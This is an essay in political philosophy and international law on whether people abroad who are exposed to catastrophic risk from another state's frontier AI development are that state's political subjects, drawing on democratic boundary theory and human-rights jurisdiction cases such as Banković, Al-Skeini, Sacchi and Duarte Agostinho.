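# Whether exposure to catastrophic AI risk from abroad amounts to political subjection

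## What is being asked when foreign AI risk is called political subjection?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of firms build them, most in the United States and most of the others in China. Some researchers and some of the firms believe such a system could one day kill a very large number of people, perhaps everyone. Most of those people live in countries that have no control over the firms. They have no contract with the firms, cannot vote for the governments that regulate them, and mostly lack legal standing in the places where the decisions are made.

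One complaint on behalf of people exposed to AI risk from abroad is that the developers put them in danger. A more ambitious complaint is that the developers, or the states that let them proceed, rule these people. On this view, power over whether people live or die is political power, and people under political power have a claim to a democratic say in how its holders use it. Political philosophers call this relation subjection. Whether exposure to a foreign danger amounts to subjection depends on what subjection is. Philosophers have argued about that mostly when discussing how a democracy could decide who its own members are, a puzzle unrelated to AI.

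### Who belongs in the demos

The *demos* is the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision, and the boundary problem is the question of who belongs in it. A vote cannot settle that question, because someone must already have decided who may vote. Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that referring the question to a second, constitution-making body does not help, because someone must then decide who sits on that body, and so on without end.

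Frederick Whelan, the political scientist who named the democratic boundary problem in 1983, thought it marked a limit of democracy. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it is unsurprising if it cannot determine who belongs to the group. Whelan accepted that even impeccable voting rests on "inescapably undemocratic decisions that defined the community in the first place", in a passage that the philosopher Robert Goodin quotes in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022).

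Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks Whelan conceded too much. He agrees that a voting procedure can't be expected to set itself up, but argues that democracy is also an ideal about who ought to have influence over what, and that an ideal can condemn a membership rule even where no workable procedure could replace it. In his example, the US government holds a referendum on where to conduct atmospheric nuclear tests. Fallout from tests over the Nevada desert would reach only US citizens, while fallout from tests beside the Mexican border would reach only Mexicans. The voters choose the border. If existing territory fixes the demos, nothing about this vote is undemocratic, which Arrhenius takes as a refutation of the territorial rule. It is hard to deny that something has gone wrong, though the wrong might lie in poisoning the Mexicans rather than in denying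 them a vote.

One of the two leading answers to the boundary problem is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that whoever a decision affects in a relevant way should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) attributes the principle's appeal to its simplicity. Its implications depend largely on what "relevant" means, which Arrhenius would explain in terms of people's interests. The school curriculum in Waco, Texas, doesn't concern Icelanders, but the hair spray that Waco's teachers use does if it damages the ozone layer.

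Goodin gives the principle its broadest reading, on which the demos includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. He does so because nobody could identify beforehand the people whom the actual outcome will affect, since that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, calls this the possibilist version. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, concludes that it calls for one worldwide democracy in which everyone may vote on everything. He accepts that sovereign states and language barriers stand in the way, and that striving for such a democracy might even be morally undesirable while people's sympathies stay as narrow as they are. But he sees no objection in principle to including too many people, since those with no stake would vote at random and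 make no difference to the result.

Goodin's version would give a Kenyan or a Peruvian a vote on American AI policy. It would also give them a vote on American school lunches for the same reason, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Andrić observes that a state would owe foreigners a vote even if it made no laws, because the laws it might have made count too. A state that banned frontier AI would therefore owe them as much of a vote as one that raced to develop it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the whole approach, grants that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of determining who should decide what.

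A different difficulty for less expansive versions is that people with a great deal at stake in a decision often have no claim to take part in it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which a woman is entitled to decide for herself whom to marry, however hard her decision is on the suitors she turns down. Similarly, job applicants do not sit on the hiring committee. Miller argues that people whose interests are at stake can generally demand that the deciders give those interests due consideration, but that this is much weaker than a right to take part in the decision.

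Supporters of the *all-subjected principle* think it explains the difference. They hold that people should have a say in a decision if they are subject to it, not merely affected by it. Miller's standard case is a person who lives under a large body of laws that a state is ready to enforce. Those laws shape the person's life by opening some options and closing others, and a vote gives the person some protection against the lawmakers. The rejected suitor has no such relation to anyone. The principle also looked narrower in practice because states mostly bind and coerce people on their own territory, so a resident foreigner would gain a vote but a foreigner abroad would not.

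Supporters of the all-subjected principle disagree about whether subjection requires a law that claims to bind a person or only the exercise of political power over her. Goodin denies that the principle is narrow, noting in his chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that states now claim a right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism, as they have long done for counterfeiting their currency. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it anyway. If they are right, outsiders who are not subject to AI developers might still have some other claim to a say.

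The choice of principle matters a good deal for frontier AI. If a chance of being killed counts as being affected, the technology affects nearly everyone alive, but whether everyone is subject to the people who build it is in dispute. An advocate who relies on the all-affected principle can easily reach a universal claim, but then has to answer the counterexamples of the suitors and the school lunches. The all-subjected principle better explains why anyone should get a vote, but an advocate who uses it has to find a relation of rule where there may be no statute and no police.

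### An example with numbers

Suppose state A lets a firm, F, train a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People in state B have no vote in A, no dealings with F and no way to escape the risk. The 1% is an illustrative assumption, large enough to be alarming but small enough that a government might accept it for the benefits.

Suppose A has about 340 million inhabitants, roughly the population of the United States, in a world of 8.2 billion. Then 7.86 billion of the people at risk, or about 96%, live outside A, and B can be any of the places where they live. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million, of which about 79 million fall outside A. This number is an average over chances, not a forecast, since in this example either everybody dies or nobody does. If the chance were one in a million, expected deaths would drop to 8,200, but the outsiders' share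 would still be 96%.

Unlike the Americans in Arrhenius's bomb-test referendum, who send the fallout abroad, the voters of A face the same 1% risk as the people of B, so they have a strong reason of their own to be careful. But the benefits may not be shared equally. If F's profits, the taxes it pays and any military advantage its system brings go mostly to A, the gamble can look worthwhile there and foolish in B. The voters of A can also vote their government out, which the people of B cannot do.

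Some people defend the all-affected principle as a way for outsiders to protect their interests, and Miller replies that a newly included minority may simply lose the vote. In a worldwide vote on F's training run, however, A's 340 million people would make up only roughly 4% of the electorate. Miller's reply therefore has little force here, at least if the outsiders agree among themselves, which they might not. The worry is instead that A's people would give foreigners nearly all control over one of A's own industries.

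### The evidence in late 2026

The best-known developers of frontier AI, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are headquartered in California, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. The United States is therefore the nearest real counterpart to A, although Americans are themselves outsiders to the decisions of Chinese developers.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and they include the possibility that models develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The filing is weak evidence about how likely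 a catastrophe is, because companies have to list what might hurt their shareholders, and long lists are common, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But it does show that a leading developer takes the possibility seriously enough to put it in a legal document. That document is addressed to people who might buy the shares, and most of the people at risk will never be among them.

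*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, is the nearest thing to an official international assessment. It drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. It covers loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Experts' views on how likely this is vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so the finding about capabilities has become outdated faster than the finding about disagreement.

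Some individuals give numbers for the risk. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Inc. Russia. A safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. These are personal judgements, as Christiano says of his own, and no accepted model exists for calculating them. They also cover different outcomes, since people could lose control of AI systems without everyone dying.

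Other researchers are sceptical of imminent extinction and worry more about cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, the systems firms are now training are less likely to resemble F's. His doubt concerns one type of model, though, and doesn't settle what a successor might do.

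This evidence doesn't show whether 1% is too high or too low. The philosophical question is whether A rules the people of B by allowing F's system, if that system really carries such a risk. A reader who thinks the risk is negligible can still answer this question, just as one can ask whether the Mexicans had a claim to vote in a referendum that never took place.

### Wronging people, ruling them and owing them a say

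People who object to foreign AI risk often don't distinguish between three claims: that A wrongs the people of B by allowing the training run, that A rules them, and that A owes them a say. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

A hiring committee that rejects an application because of the applicant's surname wrongs her, but it does not govern her, and it owes her a fair reading rather than a seat on the committee. A tourist driving through a foreign country is under its traffic laws, which may not wrong him at all. Andrić sees some case for giving even tourists a vote, because the country governs them for a few days, but he accepts that all things considered they should not have one. In an example of Miller's, a residents' association sets out to plant trees and repaint buildings. It doesn't bind or coerce anyone, yet a resident should surely have the chance to take part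 and speak up.

These claims require a defender of outsiders to prove different things. Valentini distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. The claim that the training run wrongs the people of B is about what A should decide, and A could meet it by forbidding the run without consulting any foreigners. The claim that A owes them a say is about who should decide, and it would stand even if A's government were wise and careful on everybody's behalf.

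In *Defining the demos*, Saunders (2012) uses this gap to argue against a wider franchise. He argues that groups may run their own affairs for mutual benefit as long as they do not harm outsiders, and that democracy requires them to admit outsiders only where injury is unavoidable. So perhaps the people of B are owed protection rather than a vote. But the exception for unavoidable injury may matter a good deal for AI if some state is going to allow such training whatever the others do.

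If A rules the people of B, that would explain why treating them well is not enough to answer their complaint, since the subjects of a kind autocrat can make the same complaint. If A does not rule them, it may still be gravely wronging 7.86 billion people, but they would need another argument to show that they are entitled to a vote.

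## Can people be ruled by a state whose law does not bind them?

A's law permits F to train its system but requires nothing of anyone in B. Whether people in B can be subjects of A depends on how one understands the all-subjected principle. The *legal-authority reading* requires a decision that purports to bind them in law, while on the *factual-power reading* it is enough that A exercises political power over them through the decision.

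### Being told to obey

In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the all-subjected principle its classic formulation, that every adult subject to a government and its laws has a right to belong to the demos. In the wordings Andrić quotes, Claudio López-Guerra would include everyone who lives permanently under a state's laws and binding decisions, which leaves out tourists, and Eva Erman would include everyone whose actions the laws govern. F's permit doesn't govern the actions of anyone in B, so it gives no one there a claim to inclusion under these formulas.

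But the formulas don't explain what it takes for a law to bind someone. Beckman (2023), in *The Boundaries of Democracy*, criticizes Dahl for describing subjects sometimes as people whom a state compels to obey, and sometimes as people under binding rules or an authority. These differ, since a kidnapper compels his hostage to obey but has no authority over her. Beckman also wants an account that works for chess federations and scout clubs, which can be democratic or undemocratic too. Like states, they have a system of rules, including rules about who may make further rules. For Beckman, a subject is someone whose conduct the rule-makers purport to regulate.

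Beckman considers three explanations of how a state's law binds people. According to the brute-force account, which he associates with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, laws are commands that the sovereign backs with threats. Beckman replies that a threat makes it prudent to comply but doesn't create even a purported duty. An ice storm likewise gives people a reason to stay indoors but no duty to do so.

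On the moral account, law binds people when they really ought to obey it. Beckman takes his test from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they otherwise would. Few legal systems are likely to pass. If only legitimate law made people subjects, hardly anyone would have a claim to vote, and people under the worst governments would be among those without one. Beckman rightly thinks it would be backwards to say instead that law becomes legitimate when a democracy makes it, because people would then have to live in a democracy before they could be entitled to one.

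On Beckman's own authority account, also based on Raz, officials make people subjects by claiming legitimacy and presenting the law as something people ought to obey, even if that claim is false. He adds that the officials must have *de facto* authority, which depends on people widely recognising them as legitimate. Otherwise anyone could acquire subjects by issuing a proclamation.

On this account, a resident foreigner has a claim to vote because officials expect her to obey the law, while the rejected suitor has none because the woman who turns him down claims no authority over him. Beckman explicitly denies that people are entitled to a vote on a decision merely because it affects them, or even because it coerces or dominates them. He also treats the principle as a reason to exclude non-subjects, since each additional voter reduces the influence of people who are entitled to a vote. Goodin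 would disagree, and the dispute matters because foreigners would make up nearly all of a worldwide electorate. Beckman allows that strong enough reasons could justify including non-subjects, and he insists that a state may not ignore people's interests just because they have no vote.

On Beckman's account, a ruler who stays in office only through terror, and whom nobody regards as legitimate, has power but no authority. He therefore lists the decisions of tyrannical regimes among the things to which his principle doesn't seem to apply. But part of the victims' complaint is surely that somebody rules them without giving them a say, even if they want to be rid of the regime rather than to vote in it. If that complaint makes sense, it is possible to rule people without having an authority that they recognise.

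### How far a state's authority reaches

A purely legal reading of subjection might include far more people than its supporters want. Many states claim *universal jurisdiction* over crimes such as torture and genocide, meaning that they may prosecute these crimes no matter who commits them or where. Goodin argued in 2016 that such laws impose duties on everyone, so a state that makes them must give everyone a vote on them. If Spanish law forbids everyone in the world to commit torture, it binds a Peruvian farmer who will almost certainly never be tried in a Spanish court. On the legal reading, it shouldn't matter that the law hardly affects his life.

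Beckman replies that some of these laws are narrower than they appear. Universal jurisdiction over piracy covers only international waters, and Sweden prosecutes certain sexual offences against children abroad only if the suspect is in Sweden. These are minor corrections, since he agrees with Goodin that a person can be subject to a law without ever facing prosecution. His main objection is that the wording of a law doesn't settle how far a state's authority extends. Courts and other institutions must be able to decide what the law requires of a particular person, and their decision must take precedence over the claims of other legal systems.

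Beckman gives the example of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Spanish authorities issued an international warrant for him in 1998 while he was in London, and the British authorities detained him. British institutions then decided whether to honour the Spanish request, and the British government eventually released him on health grounds. Beckman infers that Pinochet was subject only to British authority while he was in London, although Spain claimed jurisdiction over him.

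Beckman treats the American penalties on foreign banks similarly. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid billions of dollars for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Iran and Cuba. He thinks the bank had strong business reasons to pay, because it could otherwise have lost access to the American market, but that acting on such reasons doesn't amount to subjection. The EU had already passed a law in 1996 forbidding its courts to give effect to such American claims, and he takes this to show that they have legal force in Europe only if European law allows it. He concludes that no state has authority, in the relevant sense, over anyone outside its own territory.

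The argument depends on authority being exclusive. Raz thinks that law claims to give people reasons for acting that override their other reasons, including those from rival legal systems. Beckman argues that nearly two hundred states cannot all give the same person such reasons, particularly when one state forbids what another allows. But this shows only that the states' claims cannot all be valid, not that they cannot all be made. Two people can claim to own the same house, even though at most one of them is right. The legal article *The authority of universal jurisdiction* likewise describes jurisdiction as a claim that may intrude on competing claims. Since Beckman's principle depends on the authority a state claims, it isn't obvious why Spain's failure to gain custody of Pinochet means that he was never its subject.

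Beckman could answer that a claim no institution can enforce isn't *de facto* authority. That seems fair, but then membership of the demos depends partly on whose courts can enforce their rulings. This is a fact about power, so the two readings differ less than they first appeared to.

Andrić answers Goodin by accepting that a state governs foreigners when it makes laws for them, and that it falls short of the democratic ideal if it gives them no say. The state can avoid this by not making such laws. He allows that universal jurisdiction might be justified all things considered, since other ideals can outweigh democracy, but it would still fall short of the democratic ideal.

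Exempting foreigners from a state's law works well enough for a criminal code, because a Peruvian whom Spain leaves alone has no complaint left against Spain. With frontier AI, however, if state A repeals every law that binds foreigners, the people of state B cease to be its subjects but face the same 1% risk as before. If A also repeals its domestic safety rules, the risk may go up. A state could therefore have no foreign subjects and still be very dangerous to foreigners.

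Even if Goodin is right, his argument may not give the people of B a say in the decision that matters to them. Suppose A makes it a crime for anyone in the world to hack into F's computers. On Goodin's argument, the people of B should have a vote on the hacking law, but it doesn't follow that they should have one on the training run. Andrić distinguishes a version of the principle that applies to each decision separately from one that gives people a vote on all the decisions of a state to which they are normally subject. The second version could give the people of B a vote on F's permit, but only if a few universal crimes, such as hacking, are enough to make them "normally" subject to A, which seems doubtful.

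### A country that copies its traffic laws

Andrić also objects to the legal reading. In his example, Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic code, and Lazyland, to save itself trouble, passes a law declaring that whatever Bureaucracia's code says also applies in Lazyland. Bureaucracia is now considering a speed limit, which the Lazylanders strongly oppose. If the limit passes, it will bind them too. So if everyone whom a decision legally binds should take part in making it, the Lazylanders should have a vote in Bureaucracia.

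Andrić thinks they clearly shouldn't. The Bureaucracians govern themselves and don't presume to govern anyone else, while the Lazylanders chose the arrangement. He compares the Lazylanders to a man who resolves to copy another man's every decision. If the other man buys a red hat, he isn't interfering with the imitator, even if the imitator would have liked a blue one.

The example refutes the simplest legal reading, but Beckman may be able to avoid this objection. He holds that foreign rules have force in a country only if its own legal system recognises them, as when one country accepts marriages registered in another. A country can also withdraw recognition. The Netherlands, for example, decided in 2015 to stop accepting foreign marriages involving minors. On this view, Lazyland's own authority binds the Lazylanders to the speed limit, and they should complain to their own parliament.

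Unlike the Lazylanders, the people of B never adopted anything. If B had agreed to treat A's safety certificates as valid, its people would have less ground to complain about a careless certificate, because they could cancel the agreement. In the running example, they can't cancel the risk. Andrić's case suggests that being legally bound isn't enough to give people a claim to a say. It doesn't settle whether people who aren't legally bound, like the people of B, can have such a claim.

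### Rules that do reach foreigners

Some laws are meant to bind foreigners abroad. The EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and sometimes if only a system's output is used there. American export controls cover certain chips made abroad with American technology, so a manufacturer in one foreign country may need an American licence to sell them to a customer in another.

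These laws mainly bind companies, but companies can comply only through the people who work for them. On a legal reading based on the law's wording, a compliance officer in California would therefore seem to have a claim to a say in European AI policy, and a chip executive in Taiwan to a say in American export policy. A family in Nairobi that neither makes chips nor sells AI has no claim in either place, however likely the resulting systems are to kill them. If the aim is to identify the outsiders whose safety depends on foreign decisions about frontier AI, the legal reading seems to pick out the wrong people.

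Beckman's territorial test avoids this ranking. The Californian developer complies with EU law because it wants to sell in Europe, just as BNP Paribas wanted to do business in America, so neither is subject to the foreign state. The Act generally requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative inside the EU, and that representative would presumably be a subject. Everyone else abroad is in the same position as the family in Nairobi. This is more consistent, but only because the test denies that any of them has a claim.

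Whether these are the wrong people depends on why democracy matters. If its point is that people who have to follow rules should help make them, the compliance officer is a sensible candidate, while the family in Nairobi has a serious grievance of some other kind. If its point is that people should control the power others have over their lives, the family has a much stronger case. Beckman says he aims to make the all-subjected principle precise, not to justify it against its rivals, so his conclusions can't persuade someone who thinks democracy is about power rather than rules.

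Laws that reach foreigners also face an objection from international law. The two main UN human rights covenants recognise a right of peoples to self-determination, which includes a right not to live under uninvited foreign rule. A state that makes rules for foreigners in their own country without their people's acceptance arguably violates this right, as colonial powers did when they extended their laws to distant territories. A state could still legislate for its own citizens abroad if they kept their political rights at home. It could also prosecute foreigners for genocide or torture, because other peoples have accepted those prohibitions through treaties or custom. It couldn't impose its own AI rules on a people that had not agreed to them.

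This argument is more restrictive than the conventional legal view. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad unless a specific rule prohibits it. American courts later applied US competition law to foreign companies whose conduct abroad had effects within the United States. A defender of self-determination can reply that this power to legislate for others needs limiting, and that states have other ways to protect themselves from harm across borders.

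Even if the argument is sound, it identifies a wrong that Europe might do to Californians, or the United States to Taiwanese. It also suggests a different remedy from Goodin's. If foreign law violates a people's self-determination, the lawmaking state should usually withdraw the law, because a few votes in its parliament are a poor substitute for self-government. A's permit makes no rules for B, so A has no comparable law to withdraw. Perhaps a people that may not survive also has a complaint about self-determination, but it would have to be about danger, and the argument against foreign lawmaking doesn't support such a complaint.

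### Power without commands

Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and its Kin*, ties inclusion to the exercise of political power instead. He argues that democrats and cultural nationalists make similar mistakes. Both justify political power by appealing to the people subject to it, and both assume that this people exists, with boundaries, before any politics takes place. Democrats cannot derive those boundaries from democratic theory, so they end up relying on a shared national culture. Nationalists cannot draw the boundaries of a culture without politics, so they end up relying on ethnic descent. Abizadeh proposes giving up their shared assumption. He holds that the demos is "in principle unbounded" and that everyone subject to the exercise of political power should have a democratic say over it.

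So a border can't by itself justify excluding someone over whom a state exercises power, though this doesn't mean that everybody should vote on everything. In a 2011 talk with the same title, Abizadeh described democratic theory as an attempt to make political power compatible with the freedom of the people under it. If that is what democracy is for, it is hard to see why it should matter whether the power takes the form of a statute addressed to them.

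The people of B plausibly count as subjects on this view, since A's decision determines whether they face the risk at all. It would be odd to deny that A has power over them in the ordinary sense. But Abizadeh's best-known application is to border controls, where a state orders would-be migrants to stay out and threatens force against them. F's permit contains no order to anyone in B, so the factual reading has to go further than Abizadeh's example to include them.

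If a state can rule people whom its law does not bind, it may be hard to limit who counts as ruled. When the US central bank raises interest rates, people in heavily indebted countries can lose their jobs. Beckman imagines a state that improves safety standards in its factories, which makes its exports more expensive for consumers abroad. Hardly anyone thinks those consumers should have a vote on the standards. If political power means only a state's capacity to cause large effects on people, then the factual-power reading is the all-affected principle restricted to large effects. The people of B would have a claim because the stakes are high, and saying that they are ruled would add nothing.

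Goodin and Arrhenius propose treating one principle as a subset of the other, so some overlap between the two need not be a problem for them. But someone who thinks that being ruled is a distinctive complaint still has to say where the boundary of the subset is.

*Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) reformulates the all-affected principle around "social power", the ability, based on shared beliefs, to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Social power doesn't require a law. A village that shuns women who work outside the home has it, and so does a parliament, whose orders count as orders only because enough people accept them. The chapter therefore argues that democrats should care about social norms as well as states, provided they form relatively stable patterns.

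This boundary keeps the factual reading distinct from the all-affected principle, but it probably leaves out the people of B. On this definition A rules F through social power, since F applies for a permit because it accepts that it needs one. A can endanger B without such power, because a system that escapes human control could kill people, as fallout would, whatever anyone believes about it and without first making them do anything.

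It may help to compare three cases with the same 1% chance of everyone's death. In the first, the danger is an asteroid, A has the only rocket that could deflect it, and A's parliament refuses to pay for the launch. In the second, the original example, A permits F's training run. In the third, A tells B that it will permit the run unless B closes its own chip industry.

The all-affected principle gives the people of B a claim in every case, because A's decision affects their chance of survival equally in each. Beckman's reading gives them no claim, even when A makes its threat, because A doesn't assert legitimate authority by extorting B. That is hard to accept if B gives in and A is, in effect, deciding B's industrial policy. On a factual reading, A can count as ruling B when it makes the threat but not when it declines to launch the rocket. The factual reading therefore needn't be equivalent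 to the all-affected principle, because under it people can be equally affected in two cases but ruled in only one.

The original example is much harder to classify. If political power has to direct what people do, A isn't governing anyone in B through the training run, just as in the asteroid case, though it may be callous or reckless. The run does count as rule if control over whether people live or die is enough. But by that standard A also rules B when it refuses to launch the rocket, and it is hard to say how being ruled differs from having a great deal at stake in A's decisions.

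The two cases differ morally in an important way, because A licenses the danger from F but only fails to avert the asteroid. This might make A's conduct towards B much worse in the case of F. But poisoning a neighbour's well differs from failing to repair it in the same way, and neither makes anyone the neighbour's ruler. To show that the people of B are A's subjects, a defender of the factual reading needs some feature of A's power over them besides the size of the danger and A's responsibility for it.

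## Do courts place people harmed from abroad under the source state's jurisdiction?

Human-rights courts often have to distinguish between a state's power over people and the harm it does them, because most major human-rights treaties require a state to protect only people within its *jurisdiction*. Jurisdiction in this sense is a relation between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights. It is different from a claim to make or enforce laws, such as Spain's claim to prosecute torturers everywhere. If a state hurts someone abroad, a court must first decide whether she was within that state's jurisdiction, and if she wasn't, the case ends.

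The leading cases are about bombs, soldiers and greenhouse gases rather than AI, and few of the treaties involved bind the United States, the nearest real counterpart to state A. The United States cannot join the European Convention on Human Rights and has not ratified the American Convention. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has long maintained that its duties under the Covenant apply only within its territory. This section therefore assumes that A has joined every treaty mentioned below. The cases are still useful because they show what judges count as power over a person.

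### Control of a place or a person

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade. Victims and their relatives complained to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the bombing states owed them duties in proportion to their control. On this view, a state that attacks a city from the air can be expected not to kill civilians there unlawfully, even though it can't be expected to run the city's courts.

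The Court declared the complaint inadmissible in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001). It called jurisdiction "essentially territorial", with a few exceptions. The main one was control of foreign territory, as when Turkey's army occupied northern Cyprus. The Court thought the applicants' argument would place anyone a state harmed, anywhere in the world, within that state's jurisdiction. Being within a state's jurisdiction would then be the same as being its victim, although the Convention treats these as separate conditions. This reasoning resembles the objection to counting people as subjects merely because a decision affects them.

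Ten years later the Court developed a second exception, for control of persons. *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in Basrah in 2003, while Britain was an occupying power there. The British government argued that being shot by a soldier was not meaningfully different from being bombed, and that under *Banković* neither brought the victim within its jurisdiction. It accepted responsibility only for a man who died in a British detention facility. Its lawyers said that a prisoner in a British army vehicle would come within British jurisdiction only when the vehicle crossed the facility's perimeter.

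The Court disagreed. It held that when soldiers detain someone abroad, jurisdiction depends on their physical power and control over that person, whoever owns the building or vehicle. For the people who died during patrols and other security operations, it also relied on Britain having taken over some of the powers of a government, including maintaining security. One woman died in an exchange of fire between a British patrol and unknown gunmen, and nobody knew which side had shot her. The Court still placed her within British jurisdiction because she died during a British security operation. It also departed from *Banković* by allowing that a state may owe someone abroad only the rights relevant to that person's situation.

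The Court has since found jurisdiction in some cases of isolated violence at close range, such as the targeted killing of an individual on another state's territory. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it also held Russia responsible for military attacks during active fighting in Ukraine, and stressed that Russia had meant to take control of places and people there.

None of this covers the people of state B. A has no soldiers or police in B, holds no prisoners there and isn't trying to take over the country. If A's agents poisoned one scientist in B, she would probably be within A's jurisdiction. But if B has 50 million inhabitants, A's permit causes 500,000 expected deaths there without bringing anyone within A's jurisdiction. The Court has reasons for treating deliberate violence against a particular person differently from a danger A imposes on everybody, but those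 reasons concern how directly A acts on people, not how much their survival depends on A.

### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed cross-border environmental damage in 2017 in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, issued at Colombia's request. It held that people abroad are under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage originates if there is a causal link between an act on that state's territory and the violation of their rights, as ASIL's *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina* explains. The state must control the activity that causes the damage, but it doesn't need to control the victims or the place where they live.

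The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted this test in 2021, when it decided a complaint against Argentina. Chiara Sacchi and other children had filed the complaint in 2019, arguing that Argentina had failed to prevent and mitigate climate change. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sacchi, et al. v. Argentina, et al*, the Committee required that the state have effective control over the sources of the emissions, and it found that the harm to the children was reasonably foreseeable. But it held the complaint inadmissible because the children had not first tried the national courts, so it never decided whether Argentina had done enough.

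The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had already taken a similar view in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It interpreted a state's jurisdiction to include people abroad if the state's activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, and it expected states to regulate companies on their territory accordingly. It added that a state can violate the right to life by exposing people to a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. General comments have considerable influence, but they don't bind states as a court's judgment does.

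A very likely has enough control over the source of the danger to satisfy these tests, because F needs A's permit and A can refuse it. A and F control the training run beforehand, even if the feared disaster is that people later lose control of F's system. It would be perverse if A could escape responsibility by licensing something that nobody could stop later.

Causation is harder to establish. The Inter-American Court's OC-23/17 concerns people whose rights a state has already violated by causing damage. That test can't help the people of B if the damage is extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. General Comment 36 suits them better because it covers threats. A could still argue that a 1% chance is too speculative to be reasonably foreseeable, or that the harm isn't direct because it depends on what F does and then on what the system does. The first argument seems weak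 if A knew of the 1% when it issued the permit, as the running example assumes. But real governments have no such agreed figure, and sceptics about extinction would dispute that the danger is foreseeable at all.

Control over the source might also be what the factual-power reading was missing, since A controls F's training run but not the asteroid.

But the Human Rights Committee has not kept strictly to this distinction. In a decision it published in 2021, it held Italy responsible for failing to respond promptly to a sinking boat in the part of the Mediterranean where Malta was in charge of rescues. More than 200 people drowned. The passengers had called the Italian authorities and an Italian navy ship was nearby, and the Committee thought this made them dependent on Italy, even though Italy had not caused the boat to sink. On the same reasoning, the people of B might be within A's jurisdiction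 when only A's rocket can save them. The European Court took the opposite view in *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), about French women and children in Syrian camps. It held that France's ability to bring them home didn't place their treatment in the camps within French jurisdiction, even assuming that only France could help.

Even if courts applied the source test strictly, it would identify who is responsible for a danger without showing that they rule the people exposed to it. A neighbour who poisons a well, for example, would meet the test but does not rule the people who drink from it.

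### The fear of limitless reach

The European Court could have adopted the source test in April 2024, when it decided *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. Young people living in Portugal had complained that European states were doing too little about climate change. They conceded that none of the established exceptions covered the states other than Portugal, and proposed instead that a state has jurisdiction over people abroad when it controls their "Convention interests", such as their interest in staying alive. They emphasised that the harm was foreseeable and lasting, that the states had known about it for decades, and that Portugal couldn't protect them by itself.

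The Court accepted much of this. It agreed that states have ultimate control over the public and private activities on their territory that produce emissions, that climate change threatens humankind's existence, and that emissions harm people who live outside the emitting state's borders and therefore outside its democratic process. The same combination of harm and exclusion troubles defenders of the people of B, but the judges didn't think it created jurisdiction.

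The Court reasoned from doctrine that jurisdiction requires control over the person, not over her interests. It also objected on practical grounds that the proposed test had no identifiable limits. Under that test, almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could be within the jurisdiction of any of the Convention's member states, and those states couldn't know in advance to whom they owed duties. The Court feared turning the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". It added that the young people could hold Portugal responsible for its own share, but then declared their complaint against Portugal inadmissible as well because they hadn't used the Portuguese courts.

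The Court acknowledged OC-23/17 and *Sacchi*, but said that they use a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law doesn't recognise. Rocha (2024), in *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts*, considers the ruling consistent with the Court's earlier decisions, but thinks it exposes a gap in human rights protection.

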